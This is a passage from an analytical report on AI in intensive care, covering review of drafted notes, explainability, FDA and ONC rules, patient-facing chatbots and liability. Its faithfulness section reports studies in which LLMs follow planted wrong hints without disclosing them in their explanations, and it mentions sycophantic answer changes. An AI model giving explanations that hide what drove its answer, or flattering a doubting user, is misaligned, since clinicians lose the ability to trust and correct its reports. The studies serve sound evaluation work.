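In the London study, the unedited drafts of discharge summaries were already better than what the clinicians had written, which is a fair argument for level 4 where the alternative is a hurried summary or none at all. But the doctors still saw a potential for harm in about a quarter of the drafts, and many of those problems would probably have been easy to fix. Ending review now would leave these errors in place when hospitals have barely tried to improve the review process.

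Level 3 is therefore still the right choice for documentation, but reviewers should concentrate, as Zabolotnii and colleagues propose, on findings where an error would be serious. The scribe audit shows where to look:

- allergies, drugs and doses
- examination findings, and whether anyone examined the patient
- tests and treatments that the note records as done
- the main diagnosis
- follow-up, especially warning signs that require urgent care

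Software can fill in some of these fields from the record, so the LLM can't invent them. The physician then confirms the other fields one by one, while a second model checks the remaining text. This takes longer than signing the page but less time than writing it.

A hospital should also measure how often its physicians catch errors before it relies on their review. If they find 80% of planted dose errors but only 20% of missing diagnoses, the tool could fill in drug lists at level 3 while physicians write the diagnosis themselves. An ICU has to take this measurement itself, because the studies of scribes and discharge summaries took place in clinics, emergency departments and general wards, where patients have shorter records and can often correct mistakes about themselves.

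## What clinicians can see of a model's reasoning and sources

A reviewer can compare a drug list with the patient's record, but reviewing a diagnosis also means judging the reasons for it. Bienefeld and colleagues therefore require that, at levels 2 and 3, clinicians understand which data a system uses, can interpret its results for the patient in front of them, and have adequate means of controlling it. A risk score given without reasons meets these requirements poorly, while an LLM seems to meet them well because it writes out reasons whenever a clinician asks.

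Whether it really does depends on what people mean by transparency. They use the word for at least four things:

- how the model works inside, meaning the calculation that turns an input into an answer
- the reasons the model states
- the sources it cites, such as a guideline or an entry in the patient's record
- documentation of its training data and tested performance

A product can offer one of these without the others. Anyone can inspect the billions of numbers inside an open-weight model, but no clinician can work out from them why the model suggested a diagnosis. An AI scribe might link every sentence in its note to the recorded consultation while its supplier keeps the training data secret.

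Transparency also depends on the reader. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) proposes judging an explanation by its purpose, audience and language. Trained clinicians can interpret EuroSCORE II, a formula for the risk of heart surgery, because it has few factors. Many patients would need a doctor's help to interpret it, and even the doctor might not be able to interpret a formula of the same type with 1,000 inputs.

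### What ICU staff wanted to know

The clinicians in the 2024 study asked for interpretable results, and an earlier project at the University Hospital Zurich shows what that means in practice. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of software that predicts delayed cerebral ischemia, a loss of blood supply to the brain that can occur after an aneurysm ruptures. The team surveyed 95 clinicians, then held a focus group and 11 interviews with clinicians and developers.

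The developers wanted clinicians to understand the model, so they displayed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the measurements behind it. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.2 without knowing a patient's creatinine or white cell count, 0.5 with creatinine alone, 0.3 with the white cell count alone, and 0.8 with both. Creatinine adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The white cell count's value, worked out the same way, is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.6, the rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

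One attending physician did not find these values useful and said, "I am not a mathematician." The physician wanted to know whether the patient had been scanned on the day the risk peaked, whether the ischemia had occurred, and whether a drug that lowers pressure in the skull would reduce the risk. Clinicians judged the score by comparing it with the record, established medical knowledge and their own examination, which might show that a patient could no longer move an arm.

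The software could not safely answer the question about the drug because it had learned correlations from 143 patients. Entering a lower creatinine value might reduce the score even if the patient's actual risk stayed the same. An LLM would answer the same question in a fluent sentence, but that would not show that it has the causal knowledge the older software lacked.

Clinicians who judge predictions by plausibility may also reject a correct one that is new to them. The study cites a sepsis alarm whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared, because clinicians did not trust them earlier. With an LLM, clinicians are more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible. Training on medical text makes a model good at producing familiar reasons, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. The Zurich findings come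 from one hospital and one system, and only four developers took part, but the clinicians' questions would make sense in any ICU.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. They usually test this by changing the input, for example by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

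In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Loss of accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted wrong option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 65 points | 74% | Almost never |
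| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 69 points | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 74 points | 85% | Almost never |

Even Claude must have followed at least 29 of the 100 wrong hints without mentioning them. A physician reading those explanations would have seen medical reasons for the wrong answers but not the hints that caused them.

The hint was crude, and a model trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction. Nobody writes "the correct answer is option B" in a patient's record, but a referral letter may contain "known pneumonia", and a physician may mention a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion. The keyword search used to count mentions could also have missed subtle ones.

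A second experiment gave weaker evidence. The models listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, and only about 10% of removals changed the answer. They took this as a sign that many stated reasons had not driven the answer, but the remaining information may have been enough to support it. If fever, cough and an X-ray all point to pneumonia, removing the fever should not change the diagnosis, even though a physician could honestly cite all three.

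Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. That comparison rests on very few questions, since ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct. Overall, the removals slightly lowered all three models' accuracy, so some of the quoted evidence mattered.

A less direct cue had little effect on the models. When the correct answer to three sample questions was always B, they wrongly chose B on the next question in only 1% to 2% of cases. Earlier models had been more susceptible to such patterns. The paper also describes *MedOmni-45°*, a 2025 medical benchmark with seven kinds of hint, on which no model combined strong performance with safe handling of the hints.

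Outside medicine, researchers have run similar tests on reasoning models, which write out long steps before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic test, published as *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 six types of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* also cites research that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Both models are old, and the newest systems may disclose their use of hints more often or be harder to mislead.

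*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since every explanation leaves something out. A physician who finds a blood clot on a scan after a colleague suggested one can honestly cite the scan and not the colleague. This is a good reason not to read the percentages as rates of dishonesty, but when the hint is wrong, the clinician needs to know about it to correct the mistake.

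### Whether the sources support the answer

Citations are easier to check than stated reasons because the clinician can open the source. If the passage supports the claim and applies to the patient, the clinician has a reason to accept the claim, even if the model generated its answer before finding the source.

Models often cite sources that do not support what they write. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford tested seven LLMs on 800 medical questions. They used an automated system, checked against doctors' judgments, to compare each statement in an answer with its cited source. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

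These models are out of date, and an unsupported statement can still be true. A genuine citation can also mislead. A guideline for adults on a general ward may support the exact dose that is dangerous for an ICU patient on dialysis. Clinicians therefore have to check whom the guideline covers as well as what it recommends.

The source for claims about a patient is the patient's record. Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that clinicians must be able to trace important recommendations to the data behind them. They also propose giving the model a short, current summary of the patient, without outdated or duplicate entries, instead of the whole archive. A clinician could read the summary to see what information the model had. However, the summary might omit an old entry that matters, and the paper reports no measurements of how well the approach works.

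### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice leads people to trust the system more than they should. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* cites a study of sepsis treatment recommendations in which clinicians found the AI more useful and felt more confident when it came with explanations, but those ratings do not show whether their decisions improved.

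In a US experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured how accurately 457 clinicians identified the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw predictions from an image model, and some also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
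|---|---|
| Sound prediction | +2.9 points |
| Sound prediction with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps were meant to help clinicians notice when the model relied on something irrelevant, but they made little difference. With a biased model, the improvement of about two points could easily have been due to chance.

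Written reasons may work better than heat maps. In the radiology experiment described earlier, the radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate group. But they also saw GPT-4's answer, which may account for some or all of their lead over radiologists without AI. When GPT-4 was wrong, they still usually missed the right diagnosis.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that future trials would be better if they compared clinicians who see only a prediction, clinicians who also see an explanation, and clinicians who see a prediction, an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. The researchers would record what happens when clinician and software disagree. For levels 2 and 3, what happens in these disagreements matters more than average accuracy, because a useful explanation should make clinicians more willing to accept the software's right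 answers and less willing to accept its wrong ones.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions:

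- The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It works with medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on it.

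The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with the current version on January 29. The FDA lists it as final, but it is not legally binding.

For the fourth condition, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, and how developers built and validated it. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the people in the validation data resemble their own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data and help clinicians understand how the logic applies to the patient. These recommendations concern evidence and documentation more than internal workings, which fits what the Zurich clinicians wanted. They do not include a test of whether the reasons a model states reflect how it produced its output.

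The guidance particularly affects intensive care. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

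The FDA's examples show how small changes to a tool can affect whether it counts as a medical device. In some cases the agency uses enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Suggests several options for intravenous fluids from daily blood tests | Not a device, if clinicians can review the basis |
| Suggests one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
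| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a diagnosis | Enforcement discretion on the same terms |
| Analyzes the scan itself to produce the findings | Device |
| Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate action | Device |

The hypothetical progress-note tool described earlier reads a chest X-ray, so it would be a medical device. If it received only the radiologist's report and individual laboratory results, it might avoid FDA review, even though the physician could see almost the same note.

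A company thus has a commercial reason to make its recommendations reviewable. This is useful if the company links claims to evidence, but harmful if persuasive, unfaithful prose is enough to make them seem reviewable, because the product would then face less scrutiny while clinicians trusted it more. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, so companies have little direction on how to treat an LLM's stated reasons.

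### The health-record transparency rule

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified electronic health records, which nearly all US hospitals use. Its 2024 rule, HTI-1, gave developers of certified systems until the end of that year to start providing users with "source attributes", a standard set of facts about each decision-support tool.

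HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required facts, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, uses for which it is unsuitable, and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description from the software. The criterion, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), applied to both predictive tools and tools based on published evidence. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, it would probably also cover an LLM that a certified record system's developer supplied for clinical decisions. It would not have covered a chatbot that a physician opened in a web browser.

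ONC has now withdrawn these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5, which it published on October 28, 2026, and which takes effect on December 28. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as reducing developers' costs and supporting innovation.

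TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements. Developers may still have to disclose information under customer contracts, FDA rules or nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC is also working on another rule, HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of the year, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

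The disclosures could never explain an individual answer, and busy clinicians may seldom have opened them. But they helped clinicians find out whether developers had tested a model on similar patients, which no conversation with the model can establish. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* argues that doctors need to know about a system's data, risk of bias, performance and uncertainty, but don't need exhaustive explanations of the algorithm. Hospitals can still demand this information when they buy software, though a large hospital group will probably find that easier than a small rural hospital.

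### Better than a black box, or only apparently so

An LLM has an advantage over a sepsis score of 0.8 because a physician can ask it which findings count against pneumonia, which test would distinguish pneumonia from excess fluid, and where the record mentions a fever. These questions are much closer to the ones the Zurich clinicians asked than those a display of Shapley values answers.

Human reasoning is not transparent either. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* quotes clinicians who described their own work as a black box, and people justify decisions after making them. Physicians accept such after-the-fact explanations from one another, so it would be inconsistent to reject an LLM's explanation merely because it may be one.

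When a physician asks a model "Why did you choose pneumonia?", the model generates new text in the same way it produced the diagnosis, rather than reading out its earlier calculation. If the physician expresses doubt, the model may change its answer to agree, as experiments on sycophancy suggest. The physician has other evidence for judging a colleague's explanation, because they may have worked together for years and the colleague can examine the patient again.

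The disagreement is easier to resolve if clinicians treat an explanation as an argument about the patient rather than a report on what determined the model's answer. Explanations are too unreliable as reports to satisfy the framework's condition, but they can still be better than a risk score because clinicians can check their claims, whatever produced them. If the record shows a fever, a rising white cell count and bacteria in the sputum, those findings support pneumonia even if the model listed them after producing its answer.

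An argument can still be one-sided, like the invented progress note that cited true findings but left out the retained fluid. The framework requires clinicians to be able to predict and control a system as well as interpret it. An explanation helps little with prediction or control when a small change in wording can alter the answer, so control has to come from limits on what the software can do.

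An LLM can meet the interpretability condition when the product built on it links claims to evidence and the clinician has time to follow the links. Without those links, it mostly only appears to meet the condition.

### What a clinician can verify

| Check | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open the record entry behind a finding | Whether the finding is real and current | Whether the entry is correct, and what the model left out |
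| Read the cited passage | Whether it supports the claim and covers this kind of patient | Whether better evidence points the other way |
| Recalculate the dose | Errors in arithmetic, weight or kidney function | Whether the drug is the right one |
| Remove a suspect detail and ask again in a new session | Whether the answer depends on that detail | Which of the remaining details mattered |

The last check reverses the researchers' hint test by removing a possible hint instead of adding one. Suppose a referral letter calls the illness "probable pneumonia" and the model gives the same diagnosis. The physician can delete that phrase, keep the measurements and run the request several times, since answers vary. If the model now ranks excess fluid as the most likely cause, the phrase probably influenced its first answer. The product could do this automatically by hiding earlier diagnoses and showing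 the physician whether the model's conclusion changes.

A physician on a ward round cannot find out whether developers tested a model on dialysis patients, or how often its citations support its claims. The hospital should obtain or measure this information before installing the product, and again when the supplier changes the model.

How much of this clinicians can check depends on how much time they have. An attending physician in Zurich wanted to see within minutes whether a high risk score made sense, because these patients can deteriorate quickly. It may be reasonable to follow five links when choosing an antibiotic on a morning round, but not during a cardiac arrest. When a hospital sets a teaming level, it should therefore consider how long clinicians have to decide, because an LLM that is interpretable on a morning round can be a black box in an emergency.

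## Conversation with patients, a task once reserved for people

Unlike a clinician, a patient talking to an LLM usually cannot check its claims against the record. The panel surveyed by Bienefeld and colleagues kept conversations with patients at level 1 and unanimously opposed using AI for them.

The experts gave two different reasons. One wrote that AI "simply cannot properly mimic human soft skills", which is a claim about its abilities. Another objected on principle, writing that medicine is about "one human caring for another". Evidence about LLMs can refute the first reason, but the second could hold even if software could say everything a good nurse would. The only expert who chose level 2 did so because of some promising new uses, but still voted against using AI.

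The clinicians mixed claims about what patients need with concerns about their own work. One nurse said that people need human closeness to get well, a claim researchers could test. Another had chosen nursing for the contact with patients and dreaded a job that consisted of operating AI. That concern is a reason to protect nurses' work, but patients might not share it.

### Replies to strangers online

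John Ayers and colleagues (2023) produced the first widely reported evidence against the panel's view of AI's abilities. They gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Health professionals then compared the replies without knowing which were ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations, and rated 45.1% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

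Bienefeld and colleagues attribute these replies to GPT-4, but the study's researchers collected them in December 2022, before OpenAI released that model. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their replies averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. Nello Cristianini, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that the comparison was fair for this specific situation, in which neither side knew anything else about the patient. The people who asked the questions did not judge the replies, so the study cannot show whether anyone felt better or understood more.

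### AMIE with actors and with patients

Taking a history means asking questions as well as answering them. Google built the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM-based system, to do this. In a study that Tao Tu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, trained actors played the patients in 159 cases and consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians by text chat. Medical Economics reports how often physicians who judged the conversations gave a favorable rating:

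| Skill | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Reviewing symptoms across the body | 88% | 35% |
| Taking a medical history | 85% | 50% |

Text chat favors a model that can write a full paragraph in seconds, and few physicians normally consult by text. Actors playing patients also know the whole case and have no reason to hide anything, while real patients may lie about their drinking or not remember which medications they take.

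In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston primary care clinic. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their complaint, summarized what it had understood so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their physician, who received the transcript. A second physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice might do harm, or if the patient asked.

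No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors added something three times, once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%. Physicians who reviewed the transcripts found few gaps, mostly in family history. Physicians who saw the patients said that AMIE let them spend the visit checking information instead of gathering it, though in 16 of 60 surveys they had not had a chance to read the transcript.

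The study had no comparison group, and many of its authors work for Google. Patients had to speak English, own a computer and have a single complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. The researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or had mental health complaints. Patients also rated AMIE only after the supervising physician had talked to them and corrected any errors, so some of their satisfaction may be due to the physician. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger trial that should resolve some of these doubts.

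Even so, the panel's first reason no longer holds for history-taking in a case like this, where the patient has one problem and can type, and a physician will follow up.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

AMIE leads the interview, but people using an ordinary chatbot have to decide what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this situation in 2024 with 1,298 UK adults and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave participants written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked which conditions might be responsible and where the patient should seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

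| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the written scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing care. The models scored poorly at choosing care on their own, so the problem did not lie only with users.

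The transcripts show that information was lost both when users described the case and when they chose among the models' suggestions. Given the full text, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. When a user described the case, they did so in about 69, because users left out details or the model misread them. Users' final answers included a relevant condition in no more than about 34 cases, because users often did not pick the right suggestion, which was hard when only 34% of the suggested conditions were correct. Two users described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

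The University of Oxford's press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the danger to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information", which is only part of this result. Bean and colleagues describe humans failing when they interact with the tools. A column in BMJ Future Health (2026) questions whether the human is the one who fails, since sorting through vague symptoms is an integral part of a doctor's consultation. The column is right that patients shouldn't have to do this sorting. Doctors ask questions because patients often don't know which symptoms matter, as Bean and colleagues also point out. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against chatbots that wait for the user to volunteer information than against a system like AMIE.

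### Someone else's symptoms

Because the participants were describing an invented patient, supporters of autonomous AI, such as Emanuel and Baker-Butler, can object that people with a real headache would do better. Real patients know how the headache feels, can answer questions the scenario does not cover, and have more at stake than the £2.25 that participants earned.

This is a reasonable doubt about the exact percentages, but it doesn't explain the main result. People without a chatbot were also working from someone else's case, and they named more relevant conditions. When the researchers had an LLM play the patient, using the same scenarios and chatbots, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so the scenarios contained enough information. Participants also had a clear description of the case and no pain or fear to distract them, so real patients might describe the problem less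 well, even if they might read the answer more carefully.

Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk and to give every group the same task. They recommend more realistic tests once LLMs succeed at this one.

The age of the models is a bigger weakness. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-wrote the study replies that tests of newer systems suggest the same problems. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) dispute one such test, in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The testers made it choose one of four letters and discouraged clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave five newer models messages written in a patient's style, which is closer to real use, but only a study with live users can show what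 a worried person would leave out.

### The parts of a conversation

Medical schools have long taught the consultation as a series of steps. The GP in Business Standard describes one version, the Calgary–Cambridge model, in which doctors build rapport, gather information, explore the patient's concerns, explain their findings and agree on a plan. The evidence on LLMs is very uneven across these steps.

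| Part | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | AMIE with actors and 100 outpatients | Emergencies and patients who cannot type |
| Explaining results | Ratings of written explanations | Whether patients understand and remember them |
| Giving bad news | None from patients in the studies covered here | Everything beyond drafting the words |
| Comforting | Ratings of written replies, personal accounts | Whether distress falls over weeks or months |
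| Agreeing on a plan | Physicians' ratings of AMIE's plans | Whether the plan reflects what the patient wants |

LLMs are good at making medical text easier to read. Jonah Zaretsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries for patients, which lowered the reading level from about the 11th grade to the 6th. But 18 of 100 physician reviews raised a safety concern, mostly about omissions. In the British study, chatbot users also sometimes failed to take in the right information when an answer contained it.

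A physician who tells a woman that her husband will not wake up has to find the words, notice whether she has understood, stop talking when she cries, and judge when she is ready to hear more. Wachter says giving grave news needs a person, but none of the studies here tested this. Some physicians use LLMs to help word such news, according to The Straits Times' *Doctors, this is why our patients are using ChatGPT*.

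The physician who wrote that article asked ChatGPT about her own blood results after her doctor had offered only brief advice. She had assumed that the human side of medicine was beyond AI, but its patient, encouraging replies won her over. She also met a man with a highly curable cancer who asked a chatbot every week whether he could be cured, because he wanted to hear again an answer he already knew. The repeated answers may calm him or prolong his worry. The physicians who supervised AMIE raised the second possibility when they warned that the system might validate health anxiety too readily.

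AMIE also drafted plans for tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers hid these from patients and their physicians. Other physicians rated the plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, though less practical and less cost-effective. The study therefore tested how well AMIE could propose a plan, but not whether it could agree on one with a patient. CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* illustrates the difference with two 68-year-old men who have both just learned they have early prostate cancer, but for whom the best plan may differ.

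### Relatives at the bedside

Few ICU patients resemble those in the Boston study. When patients cannot speak for themselves, their relatives give the history and, like the participants in the British experiment, describe someone else's illness. The relatives may be exhausted and disagree with one another, and the patient cannot correct them.

How staff talk to a dying patient's relatives can affect the relatives' health for months. Alexandre Lautrette and colleagues (2007) studied the families of 126 dying patients in 22 French ICUs. One group had the usual meeting with staff. The other had a longer meeting, designed to let relatives speak, and received a brochure on bereavement. Relatives in the second group spoke for 14 minutes instead of five. Three months later, 45% of them had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% in the first group.

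An LLM could listen for longer than 14 minutes, but nobody knows whether that would have the same effect. In another French trial, Nancy Kentish-Barnes and colleagues (2017) had ICU staff send condolence letters to bereaved relatives. The letters did not ease grief, even though they came from people who had cared for the patient, and six months later the recipients had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than relatives who had received none. A high empathy rating from a third party is therefore weak evidence that a message will help a grieving family.

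Explaining is a more promising use. A daughter at her father's bedside at night may want to know what the ventilator alarm means while the nurse is busy with another patient. An LLM could explain the alarm in her own language. It should not tell her whether her father is getting worse, because she has no way to check the answer and may act on it before she speaks to anyone.

Agreeing on a plan is hardest when the patient cannot take part. Some physicians have proposed using AI to help work out what an incapacitated patient would have wanted at the end of life. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Provide Input in End-of-Life Decision-Making?* (2025), a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, they write that they were deeply skeptical at first. An unpublished draft from 2019 argued against the idea because computers are not moral agents. They now want to discuss how to do it well, but they still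 agree with their critics that whether AI should do this matters more than whether it could.

### What patients say they want

Almost three in ten Britons already ask chatbots about their health, according to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, reported in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), attributes patients' use of chatbots more to poor access to care than to a liking for the technology.

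Patients who have tried a medical chatbot often like it. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues found that patients' attitudes toward AI improved after they chatted with AMIE and remained more positive after the appointment. In interviews with 20 patients, many called AMIE empathetic and less intimidating than a clinic visit. They also worried about privacy and wanted it used only in primary care, not for emergencies or complex illness. In the survey, patients were least sure about AMIE's honesty and whether it would keep their information confidential.

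Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that patients were more comfortable with an AI scribe than with an avatar that talks to them. Some members of groups that have long distrusted the health system trusted a chatbot more because it did not judge them. Other patients feared losing human contact. These views come largely from outpatients, and the Boston interviewees had volunteered to talk to AI, so they are a poor guide to what the family of a dying patient would want.

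### Ratings when people know that AI wrote the text

People rate the same advice lower when they believe AI wrote it. Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice labeled as coming from a physician, from AI, or from a physician using AI. Participants found it less reliable and less empathetic when the label included AI, even alongside a physician.

In a survey at Duke University's health system, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found that people slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to those written by clinicians. They were less satisfied when told that the author was AI than when told it was a human, but the difference was little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

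The value of emotional support may depend partly on whether people think it comes from a human. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which people described an upsetting situation and received a reply from an LLM. Those who thought a human had replied found the message more supportive. The difference was largest for messages that expressed shared feeling and care, and ratings fell if participants suspected the human had used AI. People who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human.

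### Whether care has to come from a person

Someone who can check a dose makes a mistake by rating a correct one lower because an AI suggested it. It is less clear that people are mistaken to value comfort more when it comes from a person. When the nurse who looked after a widow's husband says "I'm sorry about your husband," the widow learns that the nurse is sorry. The same sentence from software expresses no one's sorrow if current LLMs feel nothing.

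A person also has to give up time to attend to someone else. A physician who stays an hour after a shift to sit with a family loses an hour at home, and the family knows it. An LLM can hold a thousand such conversations at once. Many people would feel cheated to learn that a machine wrote a condolence message, even if it had comforted them, perhaps because they value what a person gives up to write one as well as the message's effect.

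There are good objections, but they mostly concern cases where no caring person is available, and they do not show that software is an adequate replacement for a caring person who is available. Tired clinicians recite condolences they don't feel, and a patient alone at night may prefer a chatbot to silence. Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI.

The argument is strongest for comforting patients and breaking bad news. It gives little reason to stop an LLM from asking about allergies or explaining a blood test, so the panel's complete refusal was too broad. Software that takes a history could even give clinicians some of the bedside time they hoped for, if the hospital does not use the time saved to cut staff.

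### Telling patients about AI

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must stay visible throughout an online chat and come at the beginning and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

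The exemption for reviewed messages is sensible because a clinician has taken responsibility for the content, and patients would soon ignore a notice that appeared on everything. But it depends on reviewers catching errors, and most physicians in the experiment with drafted replies missed the planted ones. It also applies equally to a physician who rewrites half a draft and one who glances at it and clicks "send". Since people rate messages lower when they know AI was involved, hospitals have a reason to prefer using the exemption.

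Even when a clinician reviews a message, the recipient may not know that AI drafted it. A patient loses little by not knowing this about a lab result, but a widow who receives a condolence message may believe that the physician chose the words. Hospitals could voluntarily disclose AI's part in personal messages, or not use AI to write them.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional. A Texas law that took effect the same month requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. In an emergency they may do so afterward, as soon as reasonably possible, and they may tell the patient's representative instead. That matters in an ICU, where the patient may be unconscious. AB 3030 refers only to communications with patients, so it is unclear whether a hospital would have to label an AI-written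 update for the family.

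## Who answers for the outcome

California's exemption for reviewed messages assumes that the clinician who approves a message is responsible for it. Bienefeld and colleagues assume the same for levels 2 and 3, but only if clinicians control the system. If they don't, responsibility would pass to someone else, such as an AI developer or a health insurer.

Liability should fall on people who could have prevented the harm. It is unfair to make anyone pay for an accident they could not have prevented, and the threat of a lawsuit makes care safer only if it falls on someone who could have acted differently. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for a machine they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Even if only people can answer for outcomes, as Parsons and Rodman argue, someone still has to decide which people should.

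LLMs make it easy to separate responsibility from control. Suppose a careful check of a drafted note takes six minutes, and a physician has half an hour to sign 20 drafts. The physician can check only five, so the hospital that set this schedule has in effect decided that 15 notes will go unchecked, but the physician signs all 20.

Several parties also control parts of the draft:

| Party | What it controls |
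|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Training and model updates |
| Supplier of the clinical product | Standing instructions, which records the tool looks up, how it shows sources |
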